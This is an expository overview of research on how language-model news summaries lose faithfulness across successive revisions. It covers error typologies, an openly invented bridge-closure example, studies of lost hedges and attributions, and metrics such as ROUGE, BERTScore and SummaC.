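# Faithfulness and factual drift in news summaries written and revised by language models

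## What a faithful news summary is, and three ways of revising one

A news summary is a short text that gives the main content of a news article. Journalists have always written them, as briefs, headlines and opening paragraphs, and language models now write many too. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, dates the first AI-written summaries in Norwegian newsrooms to 2023. Someone who reads only the summary relies on it to match the article, but a model can invent a detail, leave out one that matters, or state a suspicion as fact. A summary also usually changes after it is first written. Editors shorten it, other outlets and programs rewrite it, and new events make it out of date. Each new version can correct the previous version's errors, repeat them or add new ones.

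### Copying sentences and writing new ones

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the article. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024) treats the task as one of labelling: the system marks each sentence 1 (keep) or 0 (leave), and the few it keeps form the summary. An abstractive summary consists of new sentences. The system generates it word by word, and each choice depends on the article and on the words already in place. For an article D and a summary S made of the words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on:

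P(S | D) = P(w₁ | D) × P(w₂ | w₁, D) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, D) × …

The article appears in every term, but it only influences the model's choice of words. At each step the model can pick any word in its vocabulary, and the probabilities also reflect what it learned in training, so a summary can contain things its article does not. The training goal does little to prevent this. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that most summarisation systems learned to give high probability to the words of human-written summaries, which does not necessarily reward sticking to the article.

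Copying text from the article is safer, but it can still produce an unfaithful summary. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, show a summary of an article about an expedition to clear rubbish from Mount Everest. The system built the summary entirely from fragments of the article, and put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". This suggests that the climbers died clearing rubbish, when they had died trying to reach the summit.

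### Faithful to the article, true in the world

A news summary is faithful if the source article it condenses supports its content, even if that content is false. A summary is factual if its content is true, even if the article doesn't contain it.

*Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example of a summary detail that is factual but unfaithful. A news article on the European migrant crisis referred to "Mr Juncker". A model called BART began its summary with "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Juncker did hold that office, and the first name is right, but neither the title nor the first name appears in the article. The extra details came from training. Cao and colleagues estimate this influence of training by comparing a name's probability given only the rest of the summary with its probability given the article as well. If the first is already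 high, the model can supply the name with little help from the article.

The opposite case, a summary that is faithful but false, is more familiar. It occurs, for example, when a reporter gets a figure wrong and the summary repeats it. In a sharper version of the Juncker case, the truth contradicts the article. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *FaithBench* that if a passage states that water has a smell, "water is odorless" is an unfaithful summary of it.

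Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as faults. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they improve the summary, since people draw on what they know when they summarise, and a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Bao and colleagues label additions "benign" when the article does not support them but a reader finds them acceptable or welcome. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, object to checking summaries against the article alone, because that method treats useful background and fabrication alike. They argue that it is especially unfair to human writers, who more often add context on purpose.

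But background knowledge goes stale. The title "European Commission President" was right for Juncker when the article appeared, but it would have been wrong in a summary of a 2020 article, because he left office in 2019. In an example from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, evaluators at the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in May 2025 who the Pope was. It named Francis, who had died, even though the source it cited had the right answer, Leo XIV. The toolkit's definition of accuracy covers both known truth and fidelity to the cited source, which makes sense for a newsroom that has to answer for both. The narrower standard, fidelity to the source, is more convenient for following a summary through several versions, because anyone with the article can apply it and it stays the same from one version to the next.

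*Averaging Bias* (2026) sets a strict standard of faithfulness in its instructions for a judge model, a language model that decides whether a source supports a text. A sentence passes only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Paraphrase is allowed, but a sentence fails if there is doubt about whether it meets the standard.

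Even so, the border is blurry. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, discuss an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects a sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary in which he wins the Masters Tournament six times. The two match only for a reader who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues label such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that the article entails them only when combined with outside knowledge. Juncker's title would belong in this class too. The definition keeps annotators from giving the same sentence opposite labels because they differ in background knowledge, but it does not settle whether the sentence is acceptable.

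### Claims, and a bridge in Harwick

A single verdict on a whole summary doesn't show which part is wrong, so most checking is done claim by claim. A claim is the smallest statement in a text that can be true or false by itself.

It is hard to define the smallest claim in a sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This can be split into one claim for each state, but it can also be split further, into claims such as "California exists", with no clear stopping point. A claim cut too small can also lose its meaning. In another of their examples, John Smith supports government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim is reduced to "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes regulation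 in health care may call it false. A usable claim is therefore small but keeps enough context to mean what it meant in the article.

An invented news article will serve as the example from here on. The town, the bridge and the events are all made up. The article contains eight claims:

1. Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street bridge.
2. The vote was 6–3.
3. Engineers had found cracks in two of its eight supports.
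4. The cracks were the reason for the closure.
5. Police said a lorry may have struck the bridge in March.
6. Repairs are expected to cost £4.1 million.
7. The closure led the ferry operator to add two services.
8. No injuries were reported.

Someone else might divide the article into claims differently. Claim 1 could be split into three, for the vote, the day and the decision. Claim 4 is separate from claim 3 because a summary can mention the cracks without saying they were the reason for the closure, or can give a different reason. Claim 5 needs the most care because it is true as long as the police made the remark, whether or not a lorry touched the bridge, and nothing in the article connects the lorry with the cracks. "A lorry cracked the supports of Mill Street bridge in March" is therefore unfaithful, and would still be unfaithful even if an inquiry later proved it true.

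### What a summary may leave out

A summary is meant to omit some of the eight claims, and common definitions of faithfulness allow for this. Under the annotation guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence remains factually consistent even if it omits some or all of the article's specific details. A summary consisting only of claim 8 would therefore be perfectly faithful, so scoring has to cover which claims a summary keeps as well as whether its content is correct.

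Some omissions mislead the reader. For example, a summary of the Harwick article might read, "Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street bridge, which police said a lorry may have struck in March." The article supports every word, but because the summary omits claims 3 and 4, almost any reader will conclude that the council closed the bridge because of the lorry.

*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this intuition into a procedure for checking news previews, the pairs of headline and picture that people see on social media. A model first writes down what a reader would take from the preview alone, then what a reader would take from the full article. The omission is misleading if the difference between the two substantially changes the perceived nature or implications of the event. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public discourse, similarly defines misleadingness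 as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, even if each statement in the message is literally true.

Another test, from *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), treats an omission as a form of bias when a reasonable reader would need the missing fact to interpret the main claim fairly. The example is a report that says a city's spending on administration rose 20% in a year but leaves out that the city had reclassified the budget category, which accounted for most of the rise. The BBC and EBU toolkit also lists the omission of a significant viewpoint as a failure.

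All these tests leave room for judgement about who the reader is and how large a shift has to be to count. A summary that drops the ferry services (claim 7) passes any of them, while one that drops the cracks but keeps the lorry fails. Dropping the 6–3 vote is a less clear case, because the vote means little to a reader in another country but more to a Harwick resident who wants to know whether the council was united.

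### Three ways of revising

Factual drift is the cumulative departure of a summary's successive versions from the source article, through claims that are lost, changed or made up. Dropping "may have" from claim 5 is drift, and so is losing claim 4. Whether the model can catch either error depends on what it is given when it writes the next version.

The easiest setting is revision with the article in view, in which the model receives both the article and its earlier summary. For example, an editor might ask the model to cut a 40-word draft about the bridge to 20 words. If the draft wrongly reports cracks in three supports, the model can find the correct number, two, in the article, though it may not consult the article. Newsrooms that publish AI summaries tend to work this way. According to Trattner, the Norwegian daily Bergens Tidende doesn't let AI write stories but has it write a short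 version of each finished one, which the reporter and then an editor check. NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025) describes a similar routine for "at a glance" bullet points, which journalists generate with a single approved prompt, then review and edit before publication. Li and colleagues study a more constrained version of the task, in which their system rewrites a misleading headline with access to the full article and may add at most three words.

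In chained rewriting, the model makes each version from the previous version alone, without the article. For example, a regional site condenses the local paper's summary of the bridge story, an app turns the site's version into a phone alert, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) adds the alert to someone's morning digest. Suppose the regional site's version drops the word "may" and says "a lorry struck the bridge". The app's model cannot detect the change, because the sentence reads normally and the model never receives the earlier text containing "may". Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this process in an experiment modelled on the telephone game. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 items in it, including names, sums, dates, quotations and hedges. A model received the article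 with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Each later agent received only the previous agent's message and the same instruction, and the chain continued for 100 steps. The researchers ran 100 such chains, and each step was a fresh call to the model with no memory of earlier calls.

In update revision, new source material arrives and a model revises a summary that was sound when it was written. Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Remask, Repair*, give the example of a developing story about lithium-ion battery fires in Australia. An early summary gave about 1,800 incidents and three deaths; later reports put the figures at 2,140 and eight. The model can write a new summary from all the reports so far, but Zou and colleagues argue that a full rewrite can alter sentences that were already right and hide from readers what has changed. The alternative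 is local repair, in which a system finds and replaces only the outdated words. This can fail if the system overlooks a claim that the new reports have undercut.

Updating also changes what counts as drift. Suppose that on Thursday Harwick council raises its estimate for the repairs to £5.2 million. A summary that still gives £4.1 million matches Tuesday's article but is out of date, so an updated summary has to be compared with all the reporting so far, with later reports overriding earlier ones where they conflict. The revision should then change the figure to £5.2 million, though the same change would be an invention in a chain of rewrites with no new report.

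## The kinds of error and where they come from

A model can make errors in a first draft even with the whole article in its input, and any later version starts from those errors. Since 2020, researchers have sorted such errors into increasingly specific types, and the common types have changed as models have changed.

### Two categories, then seven

Maynez and colleagues drew the basic distinction between intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material in the article, and extrinsic errors, which add material that isn't there. Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary called Sadiq Khan, the likely Labour opponent, a former mayor of London. This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he had held it. Another system renamed Goldsmith "Nigel", which is an extrinsic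 error.

Three annotators checked one-sentence summaries that four systems of the time wrote for 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, 63% to 72% of the summaries contained an extrinsic error and 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic one. When the annotators looked up the additions, more than 90% were wrong, though an addition can be true, as Juncker's title was.

To know what to fix, an editor needs a more specific label than "intrinsic". In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) proposed seven types of error, based on a linguistic theory that divides a statement into what happened, who took part and in what circumstances. Mistakes in these parts are called predicate, entity and circumstance errors, respectively. Two more types concern the connections between statements: a coreference error is a pronoun that refers to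 the wrong person or to nobody, and a discourse link error puts events in the wrong order or gives them a false causal connection. The last two types are "out of article" errors, which is another name for extrinsic errors, and grammatical errors so severe that the sentence has no clear meaning.

Annotators applied this scheme to 2,250 summaries from two collections. In CNN/Daily Mail, whose summaries average about three sentences, wrong entities and faulty pronouns were the most frequent errors. In XSum, the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues had used, out-of-article statements and wrong entities were the most frequent. XSum had no link errors, but only because its summaries are one sentence long and the scheme covers only links between sentences. A single sentence can still contain a bad causal claim, as in an XSum summary from the earlier study in which a coal mine collapsed "as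 a result of the loss of a coal mine".

### Eight errors about one bridge

The table applies the main types to the Harwick article, with the FRANK class where there is one.

| Error | Faulty summary | What is wrong | FRANK class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Police found cracks in two of the bridge's supports. | Engineers found them. | Entity |
| Wrong number or date | Harwick council voted in March to close the bridge. | The vote was on Tuesday. | Circumstance |
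| Wrong predicate | Harwick council voted on Tuesday to demolish the bridge. | It voted to close it. | Predicate |
| Lost hedge | Police said a lorry struck the bridge in March. | Police said it may have done. | Circumstance |
| Lost attribution | A lorry may have struck the bridge in March. | This is the police's suggestion. | None of its own |
| False link | A lorry may have struck the bridge in March. As a result, the council voted to close it. | The cracks were the reason. | Discourse link |
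| Invented detail | The bridge opened in 1931. | The article gives no opening date. | Out of article |
| Misleading omission | The council voted to close the bridge, which police said a lorry may have struck. | The cracks are missing. | None |

Some errors fit both the intrinsic and extrinsic categories. If a summary says "The vote was 5–4" and the article reports a different count, the error seems intrinsic because it contradicts the article, but also extrinsic because the 5–4 figure appears nowhere in the article. The simplest rule is to call any error that contradicts the article intrinsic.

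Later schemes classify the same errors differently. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on detecting such errors, describes TofuEval, a scheme for summaries of dialogue that has separate labels for stating an opinion as fact and for mistakes of tense or modality (words such as "may" and "must"). FRANK counts modality as a circumstance. *InFi-Check* (2026) instead lists a very similar change as a predicate error, in which a forecast that 2023 "should still reach" $9 billion in cinema takings becomes a report that it did. Error types with similar names therefore don't correspond exactly across schemes, and neither do the rates that studies give for them. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) adds a class for inserted information that was once true but is out of date.

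Cruder errors became less common as systems improved. *FRSUM* (2022) found so few coreference, link and grammar errors that it grouped them as "other". *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (2024) traced only 5% of intrinsic errors in newer language models' output to names that were new to the text, so a checker that looks for unfamiliar names would miss nearly all the rest.

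### Lost attributions and lost hedges

The remaining errors often change who a claim is attributed to, or how firmly it is stated. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States, and asked questions a reporter might ask. The tools rarely invented people or numbers. More often they presented opinions as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers at a hearing or a quoted source's worries. They also described documents in ways the text didn't support, for example as written for a general audience. The study covered only 40 answers on one topic and used one annotator, so it is better evidence of the kinds of error than of how often they happen.

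There is better data on hedges, though it comes from science reporting. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 one-sentence research findings as the New York Times might report them. A judge model then compared how certain each rewrite and its original sounded, without being told which was which. Certainty had changed in 44% to 75% of the rewrites, depending on the model. It had changed in 24% of the news versions that people had written of the same findings, though this isn't a controlled comparison, because the journalists may have known more than the sentence contained. Claude Opus 4.7 still changed certainty in 56% of its rewrites, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

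On these scientific findings, three of the five models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 did each about equally often. These counts include plain paraphrases as well as news rewrites. The imbalance was greater when models worked on whole academic abstracts, where 15% to 25% of claims changed in certainty and increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. Belem and colleagues had checked their judge against human readers only for single sentences, and the readers agreed poorly with one another about which text was more certain.

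### Two thousand articles as summaries and as stories

For news, the fullest count of errors by type comes from Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* They collected 2,000 English-language news articles from 2014 to 2026, balanced across seven regions and four levels of severity, from diplomacy and sport to massacres. Three small commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, each summarised every article to roughly 55% of its length. For each article, one of the three also retold the events as a story of about 200 words in the voice of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator, a neighbour or a neutral observer. The models refused to write 74 of the stories, and 1,923 articles ended up with a summary and a story from the same model. The dataset is called ReTold-2k.

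The two models that had not written a text judged it, since models tend to rate their own work leniently. Each judge read the article and the new version, checked for six types of distortion and quoted the passages that supported each decision. For stories, the judge also decided whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change. For example, a victim may leave out facts the victim couldn't have known, but no narrator may remove the person who did the harm. Summaries have no narrator, so every distortion the judges found in a summary counted against it.

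The table gives the share of texts with each unwarranted distortion, averaged over the three judge models.

| Distortion | What happens | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim Laundering | A claim loses its attribution | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective Omission | Substantive content goes missing beyond what the length requires | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented Addition | Facts or judgements appear that the article lacks | 41.7% | 54.6% |
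| Causal Fading | A stated cause becomes mere sequence or coincidence | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Vanishing Actor | A harmful act loses the person who did it | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Role Reversal | Perpetrator and victim change places | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The summaries often lost attribution, omitted information or added it, but they rarely dropped causes or actors and never reversed roles. The rates for the three common errors are rough. The judges differed so much in strictness that the standard deviation for additions to summaries is 32 percentage points, and two judges disagreed about these three errors in more than a third of cases. Park and colleagues therefore claim only that these errors are common in both forms.

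The evidence is stronger for the gap between summaries and stories on the other three types of distortion, which concern responsibility. The gap held for every judge and at every level of severity, including neutral events. When both judges had to agree, 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries contained one of these distortions. A count of wording, made without a model judge, supports this result. Summaries had 0.12 causal connectives per hundred words and stories had 0.05, while phrases attributing a claim to someone fell from 0.65 in summaries to 0.28 in stories. The authors attribute the gap to the freedom that a story allows. The stories were also shorter, averaging 194 words against 304 for summaries, so length may explain some of the loss. The additions are harder to excuse because the instructions for the stories prohibited invented facts.

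### Misleading without contradicting the article

A summary can drop an actor or a cause without contradicting the article. For example, "Cracks appeared in Mill Street bridge, and it closed on Tuesday" agrees with the Harwick article but leaves out that the council decided to close the bridge and that it did so because of the cracks. A checker that only tests each claim in the summary for a conflict with the article will pass it.

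A case from ReTold-2k is more serious. An Italian news report said that a man had persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home and had then allegedly raped her. In the story, told by a neutral observer, the man invites her to talk, and then the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The verb is active, but its subject is the conversation rather than the man. Counting passive verbs wouldn't catch this, and by that measure the stories looked clearer than the articles, with 6.5% of their verbs passive against 13.5% in the articles.

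Park and colleagues audited the stories, but not the summaries, for contradictions to see how often a story distorts responsibility without contradicting the article. Of 1,445 stories about events above the neutral level, 562 contained no contradictions. At least one judge had found a distortion of responsibility in 34.0% of those 562, but both judges agreed on one in only 27 stories (about 5%). Of 481 stories about neutral events, 209 contained no contradictions. At least one judge had found a distortion in 24.9% of those 209, and both agreed in three cases. The share would probably be much smaller among summaries, because summaries rarely omit actors and causes.

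Pairs of judges disagreed 66% of the time when a distortion of responsibility involved the perpetrator, and 3% of the time when it didn't. When three of the authors relabelled 50 disputed cases, they mostly disagreed about whether the narrator's viewpoint excused the change, not whether there was one. Two-thirds of the distortions with a clear direction made the perpetrator look less responsible.

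A summary can also steer the reader through emphasis and word choice, without omitting anything in particular, which is called framing. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compare two summaries of an article about meat labelling in South Africa. The journalist's summary says that, according to a study, shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. The model's summary says the country has been "hit by a growing scandal". Both can be consistent with the facts, but the model's wording also influences how the reader feels about them.

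Their benchmark, FIFO, covers 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, from small older ones such as BART to GPT-4 and Claude. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries as a check, and agreed that a summary was framed in 77.8% of the cases where the models had said so, but also found framing in 16.3% of those they had passed. The estimated framing rate for a group of summaries uses both figures. If the models call a share f of the group framed, then:

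framing rate = 0.778 × f + 0.163 × (1 − f)

An estimated 53% of journalists' political news summaries were framed, corresponding to about 60% flagged by the voting models. For health and science, the estimate was 31%, with about 24% flagged. The larger systems often framed more of their summaries than journalists did, and nearly all of them did so in political news. Small systems often framed fewer, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any angle. The comparison with journalists assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes with human writing, which is untested because all 320 checked summaries came from models. Framing also doesn't necessarily make a summary unfaithful. If it did, about half of the journalists' political summaries would count as unfaithful.

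### Causes that fade, appear or turn round

Causal errors fall into three kinds, which most typologies group together. FRANK puts them in the same category as errors about the order of events, and *Reading Subtext* (2024), a study of short-story summaries, has a single category for any error about why something happened.

A summary can keep two events but drop the causal connection between them, as in "Engineers had found cracks in two supports. The council voted to close the bridge." This error, called Causal Fading in ReTold-2k, is rare, appearing in 2.4% of summaries. It is also the mildest kind, since many readers will infer the connection themselves. In *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse* (2025), some summaries omitted the main causal relationship in a Reddit post even though the models had been asked to summarize it.

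An invented cause presents sequence or coincidence as causation, as in "A lorry strike in March cracked two of the bridge's supports." Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested for this error with 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations, such as one between a company's share price and the popularity of a first name. They asked models to write a headline for each abstract as a journalist would. GPT-4o-Mini implied a cause in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini-1.5-Pro in 28.9% and Claude-3.5-Sonnet in 17.5%. An earlier study had found a similar exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. The models' figures include headlines hedged with "might". They also come from 2024 models and from material designed to elicit this error, so they don't give a rate for news summaries. ReTold-2k doesn't give one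 either, because it counts invented causes together with all other additions.

Part of the explanation may lie in how models learn about events. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on thousands of statements about imaginary events, such as "event 1 preceded event 2". When the training text always named the earlier event first, the model chose the right cause 93% of the time if the test used the same order, and 2% of the time if the test reversed it. The model had learned only the position of the words. When the researchers varied the order in training, the model stopped relying on position but began to treat whichever event happened earlier as the cause.

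A reversed cause swaps cause and effect, as in "The ferry operator added two services, which led the council to close the bridge." Evidence that models are prone to this comes from question answering. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave models short narratives that told a chain of events backwards, starting with a charity fundraiser, then the wine tasting that made it possible, then the art exhibition that led to the tasting. GPT-4o did very well on similar chains told forwards, but on backward ones it often took the event mentioned first as the cause. News articles usually follow this backward order, with the result at the top and the reasons below.

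None of these studies measured how often ordinary summaries reverse cause and effect. *LongNovel* (2026) treats reversed and invented causes as separate errors, but it deliberately inserted them into summaries of novels to test detectors. ReTold-2k has no cases of Role Reversal, but that category concerns people, and a summary can identify the perpetrator and victim correctly while still reversing a cause.

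### Why first drafts contain errors

One proposed cause is that knowledge from training overrides the content of the article. Yamin and colleagues tested this with narratives that go against common sense, such as one in which a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which leads to happiness. When asked whether the job led to happiness, models tended to answer from general knowledge instead of the narrative. They did much better when they first wrote out the whole chain of causes and the researchers took the answer from that chain alone. When the models were given the narrative again alongside their chain, the errors returned for narratives told in reverse order, so the models had less trouble extracting the causes than using them.

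Knowledge from training doesn't seem to explain why models drop hedges, though. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they believed each scientific finding and found no meaningful correlation between their answers and the change in certainty. The conventions of science journalism are a more likely explanation. The models that changed certainty most in news rewriting used openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the researchers' "We find". Another suggestion is that training on human preferences rewards decisive answers, but no one has tested it on this kind of rewriting.

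Errors also arise when a model merges separate sentences. In an example from Li, Li and Zhang (2024), *Improving Faithfulness of Large Language Models in Summarization*, one sentence mentions Einstein's Nobel Prize, awarded above all for the law of the photoelectric effect, and the next mentions his influence on the philosophy of science. A model's summary said he won the prize for philosophy of science. *InFi-Check* creates errors for its test set by merging sentences. In one example, the merged sentence wrongly says that the San Antonio Express-News, which had broken a story about criminal charges, did not return requests for comment. A model could similarly merge claims 3 and 5 of the Harwick article into "Engineers found cracks where a lorry may have struck the bridge." These examples don't show what share of errors comes from merging.

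When summarising long texts, models tend to draw on the beginning and the end and neglect the middle. Li, Li and Zhang try to correct this with a method called SliSum, which divides the article into overlapping windows and has the model summarise each one, so that most passages fall near the start of a window. The method then groups sentences about the same event and keeps the most common version. With GPT-3.5, an automatic consistency score rose from 67 to 82 on biomedical papers and from 52 to 58 on CNN/Daily Mail articles. Choosing the most common version could account for much of the gain, so the result doesn't prove that neglect of the middle caused the errors. The tests also used only 100 texts from each collection. Neglect would explain omissions better than inventions, and in a news article it matters most when a qualification or a denial comes halfway down.

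Pressure to compress may contribute to changes in certainty, because hedges and attributions take up words, but it doesn't fully explain them. Cutting "Police said a lorry may have struck the bridge" to "A lorry struck the bridge" saves four words. Yet Belem and colleagues still found changes in certainty when they compared texts of matched length, and paraphrasing, which has no need to save words, altered certainty in 38% to 64% of scientific findings. The framing results don't fit this explanation either, because longer summaries were slightly more likely to be framed.

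Training examples were another source of unsupported additions in older systems. Each reference summary in XSum is the introductory sentence of a BBC article, and the rest of the article serves as the source. Journalists often put a fact in the introduction and don't repeat it below. For instance, the reference for the Goldsmith article gives the year of the election, 2016, which is missing from the rest of the text. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in 76.9% of these human-written references, so a system trained to imitate them learned to add details that weren't in the source.

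A comparison in FRANK supports this. The pointer-generator system, which can copy words directly from the article, made factual errors in 26% of its summaries on CNN/Daily Mail and in more than 96% on XSum. The references can't explain all of that gap, because the CNN/Daily Mail summaries also reuse far more of the article's wording, which makes that task easier. They also can't explain why two systems of the same design, trained on the same XSum examples, performed differently. The one that started with general language training produced faithful summaries 27% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that started from nothing. Imitating the references did have one benefit. Pastorino and Moosavi found that further training on XSum was associated with a framing rate 8 to 19 percentage points lower.

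## How a summary is scored against its article

Checking summaries by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic scores. Some compare the summary with one that a person wrote, and others compare it directly with the article. The following summary of the Harwick article will serve to test each method:

> Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street bridge because engineers had found cracks in two of its eight supports. Police said a lorry struck the bridge in March. Repairs are expected to cost £4.1 million. The closure led the ferry operator to add two services.

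The summary makes six claims. It leaves out the 6–3 vote (claim 2) and the absence of injuries (claim 8). Its one error is stating that a lorry struck the bridge, when the police said only that one may have. The descriptions below of how each method handles this error are predictions based on how the method works, not measured results.

### Counting shared words

The oldest method still in common use counts words. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures that compare a summary with a reference summary, one that a person has written. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two have in common, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Each count gives a precision P, the share of the summary's words or pairs that occur in the reference, and a recall R, the share of the reference's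 words or pairs that occur in the summary. The usual score combines them:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

ROUGE does not measure meaning. Suppose the reference is "The council closed the bridge because engineers found cracks in two supports", and the summary reverses the cause: "Engineers found cracks in two supports because the council closed the bridge." Both sentences contain the same twelve words, so ROUGE-1 is 1.0. They share nine of their eleven adjacent word pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 0.82. ROUGE-L drops to 0.50, but it drops almost as far, to 0.58, for a reordering that keeps the meaning: "Because engineers found cracks in two supports, the council closed the bridge."

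*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced exact matches with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. The method pairs each word of the summary with the most similar word of the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It then pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the summary to get recall, and combines the two in an F1 score. This gives credit for paraphrases that word counts miss, such as "consumers prefer imported cars" for "people like foreign cars". But in the reversed sentence about the bridge, every word still appears in the reference, and its embedding changes only because its position does, so the score should stay close to 1.

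Zhang and colleagues expected embeddings to cope better with changes in word order, and they help a little. One test used pairs of sentences in which swapped words can change the meaning, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of paraphrases from non-paraphrases scores 1, BERTScore reached 0.685 and ROUGE-L 0.536. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of people and language models writing together, gives an example in which the prediction reverses cause and effect but BERTScore is still high. In the reference, an improvement "enables" a model to reach larger capacities, while in the prediction the improvement "is caused by" the increase in capacity.

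Other small edits that change the facts have just as little effect on scores. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to put an error into every sentence of a set of reference summaries by replacing a few words, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore barely fell.

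Losing the hedge would barely lower the Harwick summary's score. Against a reference that reads "Police said a lorry may have struck the bridge in March", the version without "may have" gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.90, and two missing words would have even less effect on the score of a whole summary. BERTScore would probably fall just as little. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of how AI agents store information in memory, found that a hedge leaves a detectable difference in a sentence's embedding, but one that doesn't stand out in a similarity search.

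Faults in the reference also distort both measures. In a collection such as XSum, where most references contain material that the article lacks, a system can score higher by inventing the same kind of material. Researchers still report both scores, but *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), for example, also measures factuality separately.

### Testing whether the article entails the summary

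Entailment scoring needs no reference summary. A model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Early attempts that entered the whole article as the first text and the whole summary as the second did little better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to training, because entailment models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences. In its example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no support in the four-sentence article, yet the model gave a probability of 0.91 that the article entailed the whole summary.

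SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the model on every possible pair. For each summary sentence it keeps the highest entailment probability that any article sentence gives, on the reasoning that one good source is enough. It then averages these values. For a summary of N sentences:

score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

where m₁ is the highest entailment probability for the first summary sentence, m₂ for the second, and so on. In the example the three values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67, and the 0.04 points to the bad sentence. Deleting that sentence raises the score to 0.985.

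Because the method keeps only the highest value, a single wrong estimate can distort the score. A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the values. It sorts the probabilities for each summary sentence into 50 bands, and a small trained component turns the distribution into a score.

Comparing sentences in pairs has a more basic weakness, because the evidence for one summary sentence often comes from several places in the article. The first sentence of the Harwick summary combines the vote, the cracks and the reason for the closure. If the article gives these in three sentences, none of them entails the whole, and a faithful sentence gets a low score. The sentence about the lorry closely resembles one sentence of the article, so it can score well even though it drops "may have". Suppose the other three sentences score 0.95 each. If the entailment model gives the lorry sentence 0.10 because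 of the missing words, the summary averages 0.74. If it gives 0.90 despite the change, the summary averages 0.94 and appears faithful.

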